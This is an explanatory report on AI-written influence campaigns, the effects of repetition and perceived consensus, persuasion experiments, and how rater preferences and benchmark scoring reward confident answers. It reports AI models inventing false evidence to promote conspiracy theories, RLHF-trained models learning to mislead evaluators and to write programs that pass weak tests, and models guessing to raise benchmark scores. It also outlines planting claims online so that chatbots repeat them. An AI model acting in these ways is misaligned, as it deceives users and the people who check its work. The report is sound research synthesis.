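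## Can AI spread a claim by repetition at scale?

Before AI language models, anyone who wanted a thousand accounts to post that the capybara is a marsupial could pay people to write a thousand versions or have every account post the same sentence. A model can now write the thousand versions in minutes at almost no cost, so one message can look like the separate opinions of a thousand people.

Readers who notice identical copies of a message may suspect that someone is trying to persuade them, as happened with the founder of the microcredit system. Software can also find the copies. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates discussion on the messaging service Telegram, notes that researchers used to identify spam campaigns by looking for many accounts pushing the same content at the same time, and that AI makes such signs easy to avoid. According to *IO Factory* (2026), another simulation project,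 AI accounts can promote the same story while writing in different voices and joining a conversation at different moments.

Rewording a claim doesn't clearly weaken the effect of repetition, so a campaign can disguise its copies by varying the wording and still keep most of that effect. It is less clear whether varying the wording makes the claim more persuasive.

### Copied posts and AI paraphrases

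Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested this with real messages from two American campaigns of 2020. #StopTheSteal spread false claims about the presidential election, and #Plandemic spread the false claim that elites were using the coronavirus to gain money and power. The researchers found posts that many accounts had copied, then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each one ten times while keeping its meaning.

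One copied post falsely claimed that "the vaccine remains substantially more dangerous than the virus". An AI paraphrase began "Heads up, the vaccine is more unsafe than the virus!" The wording of the paraphrases was on average 44% more varied than that of the copies, while a computer measure of similarity in meaning fell by only about 7%.

The experiment had 1,200 American participants. About a third saw pages on which seven of the ten posts were copies, about a third saw seven AI paraphrases instead, and the rest saw control posts. Each person read one campaign and answered questions about it, then did the same for the other. The table shows differences from the control group, with 95% intervals. Belief is on a six-point scale, and consensus is on a separate scale.

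| | Copies | AI paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) |
| Belief in the campaign's broad claim | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.21) | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) |
| Belief in a related claim | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.26) | 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) |
| Perceived consensus on the broad claim | 1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) | 1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) |
| Willingness to share a post | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) |

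Neither the paraphrases nor the copies significantly raised belief on any of the three measures, and their effects on belief didn't differ significantly. The paraphrases did make people think that more of the public accepted the broad claim, while the copies had no significant effect on this. But the difference between the two was not significant either (0.53, −0.96 to 2.02), so the result doesn't show that paraphrases worked better.

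The clearest result was that copies made people less willing to share, which could slow a copied campaign, although the direct comparison with paraphrases was again not statistically significant. Paraphrasing didn't hide the attempt to persuade. Participants rated the intent to persuade at 5.1 out of 6 for copies and 5.2 for paraphrases, perhaps because seven out of ten posts making the same point looks like a campaign in any wording.

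The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of this kind of repetition on belief. People mostly rejected the claims, with average ratings between 2.5 and 2.9, which left less room for an effect to show. For each campaign, each person also rated either only repeated claims or only new ones, and the effect of repetition tends to be weaker when people can't compare the two. The interval for the paraphrases' effect on ratings of the exact claim includes gains of 0.13 to 0.20 points, about what other researchers have found for repeated headlines.

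The result on consensus also calls for caution, because Dash and colleagues made more than a dozen comparisons, enough for one to reach significance by chance. Similar effects in other experiments make the result more believable.

In unplanned analyses, Dash and colleagues found that the paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim 0.30 points more among Republicans than among Democrats (0.01 to 0.60). Perceived consensus also rose more among Republicans. Both differences still need to be tested in a future study, especially since party may not be the cause. In the control group, average belief was 3.9 among Republicans and 2.0 among Democrats, so Republicans were nearer the middle of the scale, where gains are easier to detect.

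Dash and colleagues think their results probably understate the effect of a real campaign, which can repeat a claim over weeks. But they asked people to read a page on which most posts made the same point, and few real feeds are that one-sided, so the results could also overstate the effect.

They also tested five AI-text detectors on the #StopTheSteal posts. The detectors' average accuracy on copies and paraphrases ranged from 51% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. A platform could instead look for posts with similar meanings, since the paraphrases kept most of the original meaning, but it would also catch real people who happened to agree with each other.

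### What people think others believe

Repeating a claim can make people think that more of the public believes it or already knows it. This is the illusory consensus effect, which Dash and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Jalbert and Pillai. *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* reports experiments with 6,273 Americans in which seeing false content raised people's belief that others believed it as much as it raised their own belief in it. People also overestimated how widely others believed false statements, but not how widely they believed true ones.

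Overestimating how many people believe a claim can affect even someone who isn't persuaded by it. A shopkeeper who knows that a rumour about a rival is false may still keep quiet if she wrongly thinks the whole town believes it.

A few speakers can create the impression of a consensus. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) had 177 students read comments in favour of preserving open land, supposedly from a focus group of New Jersey homeowners, and then estimate what share of the state's homeowners agreed. They estimated 57% on average after one comment, 66% after three comments from the same person, and 72% after three from different people. The pattern held among students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken.

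Across their studies, Weaver and colleagues found that one person speaking three times was on average 90% as influential as three people. That figure compares total estimates of support, including the support people would have assumed after a single comment. In the New Jersey study, one person speaking three times raised the estimate 9 points above that baseline and three people raised it 15, so the one speaker had about 60% of the effect of the three.

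Knowing what a group thinks protected people from the effect of repetition only briefly. In another experiment, 196 Princeton students read comments in favour of opening professional schools, such as a law school, which students there generally opposed. When asked immediately, they did not let one student's repetition affect their estimates of overall support. After about five minutes spent reading an unrelated article, those who had seen three comments from one student estimated overall support at 4.4 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for those who had seen one comment.

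### Many voices or one voice repeated

If many voices persuade more than one, AI paraphrases should be more persuasive than a single account repeating itself. *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (Pillai and Fazio, 2024) tested that premise in three experiments with 718 people. The experiments used true headlines about 36 events, each covered by several news outlets in different words. Participants saw some of the stories three times, scattered among others, then rated both these and new stories from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

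| What varied between the three showings | New | Repeated without variation | Repeated with variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, with no source shown | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| Person sharing the headline | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Both wording and person | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

Repetition raised belief by 0.13 to 0.20 points in every case, and the variation made no significant difference. The last row is closest to an AI campaign, because three different people shared the story in three different wordings. Judging by the 95% interval, this raised belief by at most 0.08 points more than one person posting the same headline three times.

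Participants only vaguely remembered who had shared what. In the last experiment, they estimated that an average of 1.8 people had shared the headlines that came from one person, and 2.1 the headlines that came from three. Even the third of participants who remembered this best showed no difference in belief between headlines from one person and headlines from three. Participants estimated that 60% of social media users would believe a repeated headline, whether one person or three had shared it, compared with 56% for a new one.

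The extra speakers did affect perceived consensus in the New Jersey study, probably because the comments appeared together with names attached, which made the speakers easy to count. Pillai and Fazio's participants would have had to keep count across dozens of unrelated headlines. Research described in Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* also suggests that people count sources properly only when it is easy. When the relationship between the sources was clear, people were more convinced by several independent sources than by several that relied on the same source, though they still gave the latter some weight.

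AI accounts posing as different people may therefore be most useful in a comment thread, where readers see them side by side. In a busy feed, one persistent account may do nearly as well. Pillai and Fazio's experiments may also understate what fake accounts can do, because the sharers in them only passed on headlines. When participants were asked why, only 11.5% said the sharers believed the headlines or thought them accurate. An AI account can also vouch for a claim, for example by saying it has seen a capybara's pouch.

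### What AI-assisted campaigns have done

Simulations show how such a campaign might work. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), coordinated AI agents quickly shifted beliefs in a simulated population. But simulated people change their beliefs according to the rules or model the researchers chose, so this isn't evidence of how easily real people would change theirs.

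Much of the evidence about real campaigns comes from OpenAI, which reports on some of the accounts it bans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two campaigns that probably originated in China. In one, operators posing as ordinary Americans used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. In the other, operators asked for batches of short, colloquial comments on subjects including tariffs and technology. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

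In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian and a Russian campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for.

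| Campaign | What the operators used AI for | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, data centres | Comments, images, account management | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| Chinese, tariffs and technology | Batches of comments, cartoons | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| Iranian, comments | Batches of comments in English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies |
| Iranian, articles | Editing articles and pitching them to editors | About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers |
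| Russian, research centre | Internal reports, fake leaked documents, scripts for recordings | Some false claims prompted fact-checks and official denials |

The campaigns that flooded social media with comments attracted little attention. Wider reach came from established outlets and forged documents, which don't depend on mass rewording. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category Five for impact, the highest level it had seen in a campaign it disrupted, but in most cases it hadn't seen the operators use its models to create campaign material. OpenAI rated the Chinese activity Category One, meaning that the activity stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further.

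This fits what OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said about earlier campaigns in a Michigan Public report (2024). AI helped operators produce more text and translate it better, but didn't solve their main problem of getting it in front of people in a credible way.

These cases may not be typical, because OpenAI sees only the campaigns that use its own models and that it catches. It may also have mixed motives in reporting them, since the Chinese campaigns attacked its industry but used its product. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a Chinese effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines, where OpenAI can't monitor them. A well-hidden campaign could be reaching far more people than the ones in the table.

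Likes, views and official denials also don't measure belief. People can believe a post without liking it, or share it to mock it. To find out whether a campaign changed minds, researchers would have to compare the beliefs of people who saw it with those of similar people who didn't, ideally measuring both groups before and after the campaign.

A campaign could also target chatbots. If an operator fills websites with many versions of a claim, a chatbot may find them in a web search, or learn from them in training, and repeat the claim to its users. Those users might then treat the chatbot as another independent source. Planted articles like the Iranian ones could serve this purpose, but counting them wouldn't show whether they had influenced any chatbots. Researchers would need to ask chatbots the questions ordinary users ask, measure how often the answers repeat the claim, and trace those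 answers back to the planted text.

### How many people could a campaign persuade?

A rough estimate can use the bell curve from signal detection theory:

extra believers = N × [Φ(z(p) + s) − p]

N is the number of people who read the claim, p is the share who would have accepted it anyway, and s is the increase, in standard deviations, in how true the claim feels to readers. Φ reverses z by turning a position on the bell curve back into a share.

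The average effect of repetition for news headlines, 0.17, is a reasonable value for s soon after one reading. If the effect fades as it did for trivia, about a fifth of it remains after a month. The table gives the number of extra believers per 1,000 readers.

| Share who would accept the claim anyway | Soon after reading | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67 | 14 |
| 20% | 51 | 10 |
| 2% | 10 | 2 |

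These figures are uncertain, since the 95% interval for headlines runs from 0.01 to 0.34. The last row also assumes that repetition raises the perceived truth of claims that almost everyone rejects. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) conclude that it does, based on a simulation and an experiment in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*.

Suppose AI accounts publish 100,000 posts making a claim that 20% of people would accept anyway, and each post gets ten real readers. If every reader is a different person, a million people read the claim once, which produces about 51,000 extra believers in the short term and 10,000 after a month. If instead the same 40,000 people read 25 posts each, the effect on each person might double, as it roughly did for trivia after 27 showings, but that would produce only about 4,300 extra believers in the short term.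 AI makes it inexpensive to write this many posts but doesn't provide real readers, and if only other fake accounts see the posts, there are no extra believers.

AI's wording probably won't make a claim much more persuasive. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) showed people in 27 European countries headlines about the war in Ukraine, half of them written by AI, and found minimal differences between the AI-written and human-written headlines in how much people believed them or intended to share them.

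Other messages compete for the same readers. Some will contradict the claim, and a correction can more than cancel the effect of seeing the claim. Others take up attention. If every campaign uses AI to post ten times as much, and people still read the same number of posts a day, the campaigns can't all get ten times as many readers. They may crowd out ordinary posts for a while, but after that they can only take readers from each other.

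A serious forecast would therefore require data on how many real people read the claim, how often and over what period, what they already believed, what else they heard about it, and how many posts the platform removed. It would also require evidence on whether people who wrongly think a claim is popular come to believe it or act on it. Experiments give rough values for the effect of one reading and how quickly it fades. Reports on real campaigns mostly count posts, articles and likes, so the number of real readers, which affects the forecast most, is still a guess.

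## How much of the advantage of true claims survives?

Suppose people are about to judge a set of claims they have never met before, and true claims seem truer to them than false ones by 0.6 standard deviations on average. If we pick one true claim and one false claim at random, the true one will seem truer 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The formula is:

share of pairs in which the true claim seems truer = Φ(gap ÷ √2)

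The gap is the distance between the centers of the two bell curves, and Φ turns a position on the bell curve into the share of the curve that lies below it. The √2 is there because the difference between two claims varies more than either claim alone.

Suppose people have already met the false claims but not the true ones, and that this lifts the false claims by 0.37, the average effect of repetition that Ye and colleagues found. The gap shrinks to 0.23 and the share falls from 66% to 56%, losing about three-fifths of its margin over the 50% expected from guessing. If people have met both kinds of claim equally often, the share stays at 66%, and if they have met only the true ones, it rises to 75%.

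The 0.37 is only illustrative, because it doesn't measure the lift on the scale of single claims. Researchers typically average each person's ratings of many statements, and g divides the effect of repetition by how much those averages vary between people. Averages vary less than ratings of single claims, so the same lift gives a larger g.

Schmidt and Heck's experiments on obscure and well-known statements allow a more realistic estimate, because they recorded how often people called individual statements true. The table shows the results of converting those shares into positions on the bell curve and applying the same formula.

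| Claims that people have met before | Illustration | Obscure statements | Well-known statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 58% | 86% |
| True and false | 66% | 57% | 83% |
| Only the true ones | 75% | 64% | 88% |
| Only the false ones | 56% | 51% | 81% |

Repeating only the false statements removes nearly all of the small advantage true ones had when people know little about the subject, but most of the advantage survives when they know more. These estimates are rough because they again treat averages as one person's results.

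More repetition of false claims further reduces the advantage of true ones, but not in proportion. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, true claims gained about twice as much from 27 showings as from one. If the same holds for false claims, showing only those 27 times would lower the illustrative 66% to 46%, so a false claim would seem truer than a true one more often than not. Also showing the true claims once would raise the figure to 56%.

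The calculation doesn't depend on exactly how repetition increases belief. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* analyses both people's answers and how quickly they give them. It attributes the effect partly to a bias towards answering "true" and partly to people gathering support for that answer faster. Either could increase belief in both true and false claims.

The same reasoning applies to ease and confidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) describes research in which adding images to news headlines made both true and false ones seem more accurate. If every headline has a picture, readers may be no worse at telling them apart, but a site that illustrates only its false stories gives those an advantage. Confidence can also favor false claims. A careful doctor says that a treatment "may help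 some patients", while someone selling a useless supplement says that it works. The confident tone helps only the seller's claim, though nobody has measured its effect in a way that would let us include it in the table.

### Advisers who are always right or always wrong

A persuader can also give reasons, and these might favour true claims enough to make up for the advantage they lose to repetition. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments, but none varied repetition, simple wording or how sure the adviser sounded, so they mostly measure persuasion as a whole.

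Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mainly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were in each answer. Jones and colleagues then had them discuss five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser assigned to argue for a particular answer. The adviser argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

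In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one people had answered with little confidence, averaging little more than 20%. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser, who disagreed, was always wrong. In the fourth, it was one they had answered confidently, and their answer was equally likely to be right or wrong. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

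| Participants and adviser | Starting answer | Feedback after each question | Adviser right 4 times out of 4 | Right twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students, AI | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 128 students, AI | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 106 students, AI | Sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 97 students, AI | Sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 140 adults, AI | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
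| 123 adults, human | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment had 420 students, but 217 of them received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The fourth had 386 adults, of whom 263 made the decisions and the rest played the human advisers.

In the third experiment, students without feedback followed the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%.

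The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because every adviser in that experiment was wrong on the fifth question. A good record therefore made students more likely to give up a right answer, even though they had been 95% sure of it on average. Across the two kinds of adviser, students gave up the right answer an average of about 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without it. Feedback sensibly moved their trust from the bad adviser to the good one, but it did not protect them when the good one was wrong.

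### When true answers had an advantage

Jones and colleagues found no truth advantage when people were unsure of their answers. In the first experiment, the AI persuaded people 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer to the fifth question and 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, a difference well within what chance would produce. They found no difference in the second experiment either.

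The fourth experiment, where people started out confident, did find a truth advantage. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones. The AI adviser, GPT-5, succeeded 78% of the time with right answers and 63% with wrong ones, a difference just short of significance. The truth advantage therefore looks about half as large for the AI, but its size did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers.

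Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with someone and the AI's record couldn't explain the result. They estimated a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point when people were 50% confident in their original answer, and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. The increase came mainly from people whose original answer was right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated success rate in changing their minds fell from 82% to 60%. For people whose original answer was wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

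True answers gained mainly because people who were confident and right were hard to mislead. But participants gave only 21% of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of all original answers were both confident and right. That share would be higher on easier questions, but people often consult an AI because they don't know the answer. People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a subject answered more accurately but were no harder to persuade.

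Confidence in a right answer may protect people only if they hear the other side's reasons. Among students in the third experiment who got no feedback, one-line hints that only stated an answer changed minds on the first four questions 25% of the time when the answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. Conversations changed minds 81% of the time when the answer was right and 48% when it was wrong. The hints are the closest these experiments come to testing expressed confidence alone, and they gave right answers no advantage.

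The contrast with conversations is less certain than it looks from those numbers. On the first four questions, each adviser in this experiment was either always right or always wrong, so its record could have contributed to the contrast. Jones and colleagues think this is unlikely, because without feedback the record made no difference on the fifth question. But on the first question, before there was any record, the conversations succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 59% with wrong ones, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

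Human advisers had particular trouble arguing for wrong answers they didn't believe. When their assigned answer differed from the one they had originally given, they succeeded 74% of the time if it was right and 26% if it was wrong. When they defended their original answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. Much of the advantage of true claims among human persuaders may therefore come from people being poor at deliberate deception. If so, the advantage would be smaller against a persuader who lies well or sincerely believes the falsehood.

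### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran a more direct test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and kept only participants who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. An AI then argued for or against the theory. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing against them almost always meant arguing for the truth.

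The first three experiments had 2,724 participants and used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In two of them, one using a version with almost all safeguards removed and the other using the standard version, the researchers told the model that it could invent evidence. In the third, they told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested four newer models with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the AI's claims for the theory that a fact-checking system rated false. It leaves out one of the newer models, GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow instructions to promote the theories.

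| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at refuting one. The 95% intervals are consistent with an average truth advantage of at most 1 point with the safeguards removed and 3.6 points with the standard model. Removing the safeguards made little difference because the standard model argued for the theories just as readily.

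People didn't seem to notice anything wrong. In the first experiment, their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after it argued for a conspiracy theory, compared with 0.37 after it argued against one.

The averages don't show one difference that favours the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued in favour. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because average belief started at 55, which left a little more room to fall than to rise.

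The instruction to be accurate also created a truth advantage on average. It cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left the fall nearly unchanged. In 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to. It often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. When the model argued for the theory, it was 64% as effective as the standard model without the instruction. By a rough calculation, the conversations in which it didn't try and its lower effectiveness in the rest contributed about equally to the smaller rise in belief.

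The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment, and those in the accuracy experiment were about eleven years younger on average. But a difference between the groups would probably also have changed how effectively the AI argued against the theories, which barely changed between experiments.

Accuracy didn't remove the problem completely. A model can mislead people by choosing true facts that look suspicious and leaving out the context. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the accuracy experiment, promoting a theory raised belief in it by about 5 points.

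GPT-5.2 behaved much like the model that the researchers had told to be accurate, even though it wasn't told to be. When instructed to promote a theory, it argued against the theory 62.5% of the time and refused another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points. The other three newer models nearly always followed the instruction, so this protection depends on how a developer builds its model.

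Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, some people had heard the AI argue for a theory. Afterwards, the researchers told them that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, people rarely get corrections this quick and specific.

### Why true claims do better in some experiments

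The two sets of experiments agree more closely than they seem to. Jones and colleagues measured confidence from 0% (a pure guess) to 100% (certainty). On the belief scale for conspiracy theories, a pure guess is 50 and certainty is 0 or 100, so a belief of 25 or 75 corresponds to about 50% confidence. Nobody in the conspiracy experiments started out surer than that. At 50% confidence, Jones and colleagues estimated a truth advantage of only 1 point, so their results would predict what the conspiracy experiments found, which was no clear average advantage.

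The advantage of true claims depends on the type of question too. True answers had a large advantage in the reasoning puzzles used by Trouche and colleagues, probably because readers could check every step of the argument. Jones and colleagues included a similar question, which asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days was half its final size. The answer is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions, it never conceded. A listener can check the doubling with simple arithmetic, but has no similar way to check an invented document about a secret government programme.

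How much room people had to move on the scale explains less. It helps explain the large effects that Jones and colleagues found, because their AI adviser always disagreed with people on the last question, which left plenty of room to move them. In the third experiment's earlier conversations, people's confidence moved 53 points towards the AI's answer when it disagreed with them, and 8 points away from it when it agreed. But on the last question the AI disagreed whether it was right or wrong, so a lack of room can't explain why right answers had no advantage there. Lack of room is a bigger concern in the quiz by Liu and colleagues, where people already tended to favour the right answers.

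The remaining factor is how well the persuader can invent support for a false claim. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI conceded in 8% of conversations when it had to defend a wrong answer, and in only 1 of 1,467 when it had to defend a right one. With these concessions excluded, the overall truth advantage was slightly smaller and no longer quite statistically significant, although the link with people's confidence remained. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. Part of the change came from dropping some of the questions that had produced the most concessions, but on the remaining questions, the older GPT-4.5 had still conceded 4.6% of the time when defending wrong answers. If newer models are better at defending false answers without conceding, true answers lose one source of their advantage.

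Newer models aren't necessarily more accurate when they try to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out more than two years later.

Making up more claims doesn't always persuade people more, though. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories more than Gemini 3 Pro did, even though fewer than half as many of its claims were rated false. A persuader may need only a few convincing false claims where true evidence is lacking. That would also explain why the instruction to be accurate made arguments for conspiracy theories less persuasive but not arguments against them, which had plenty of true evidence.

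### Who passes the claim on

People who change their minds may repeat their new beliefs, which affects how often others encounter true and false claims. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it.

When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite significant, and by only 4 with Gemini. These models had changed private belief about as much in both directions, so people seem to have been more cautious about spreading the theories than about believing them. The posts were hypothetical, but if people behave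 this way on real platforms, they will repeat true claims more than false ones.

An organised campaign can reverse that. Going back to the illustrative numbers, suppose each true claim has reached 40% of readers before they judge it and each false claim has reached 20%. A true claim will then seem truer than a false one in about 68% of pairs. If a campaign gets the false claims in front of 80% of readers, the figure falls to 62%. It rises to 66% only if the true claims also reach 80% of readers.

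## Do the same cues distort the judgments used to train and check AI?

Developers train chatbots partly on judgments about which answers are better. They pay people to make these judgments, and they also use AI models as judges because models are faster and cheaper. If either kind of judge favours answers that sound sure or familiar, training can make the chatbot more likely to give such answers.

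The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly. A common formula for the reward model is:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

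Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Raters who prefer confident text pass that preference on to the reward model through their choices. Suppose two answers are identical except that one begins "I'm not sure, but", and raters choose the one without the hedge 55% of the time. The reward model will learn to score the unhedged answer about 0.2 points higher. The chatbot can then gain 0.2 points on every answer by dropping the hedge, whether or not it has good reason to be sure. A slight preference among raters can therefore produce a large change in the chatbot. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting far from the original model, which limits the change but doesn't reverse it.

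### What raters missed

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, then marked the errors. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error.

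| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

The authoritative answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers found errors in them less than a third as often. Simple wording made much less difference to what crowdworkers reported. The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only about 60 answers of each kind and knew what they were testing. Models told to be cautious also refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%.

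Answers that sounded more assertive got higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that tone raised the marks. But a developer who trains a model on such marks will reward assertiveness either way.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias in the training process. They gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the start of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. The reward model thus penalised hedging but gave no bonus for words like "certainly", which a chatbot doesn't need in order to sound sure.

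The human choices used to train the reward model showed the same bias, but it was much weaker. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. By the formula above, the reward model's scores imply that raters would choose a plain opening over a hedged one more than 99% of the time. The model may have exaggerated a mild preference, although it was scoring openings with no answer after them, which is an unusual test.

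Zhou and colleagues also compared the same models before and after RLHF. The earlier versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the later versions did the opposite.

These studies don't show whether training makes a model better at misleading the people who check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested that directly with small models. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly. The table shows how often they approved wrong output.

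| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely improved. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less, so the problem came mainly from what the training rewarded.

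The problem was partly tone, but after training, the model that answered questions also invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, the opposite of what we would expect if being easy to read won approval. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass.

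Later models' wording was still a poor guide to their accuracy. Rathi and colleagues gave three models from 2024 exam questions in five languages and told them to express certainty or doubt in each answer. Strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure than when it hedged, but the two Llama models were not.

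### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also compare models on standard tests, and the scoring can encourage false confidence even when no human rates the answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models behave like students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it.

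Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and says "I don't know" to the rest. It scores 80. A second model has the same knowledge but guesses on the other 20 questions and gets 5 right. It scores 85 and ranks higher, although it gave 15 false answers. A model trained to do well on such tests will learn to guess.

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace such errors partly to a model's initial training on text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the tests don't reward that answer.

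*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including SWE-bench for programming and GPQA for science. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the marking of these main tests, because adding a few separate tests for false statements would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

Taking points off for wrong answers would change the incentive. If a wrong answer loses k points and the model has a probability p of being right, the average score from answering is p − k(1 − p). Answering scores higher on average than leaving a blank only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. In the example above, the cautious model would still score 80, but the guesser would score 85 − 45 = 40.

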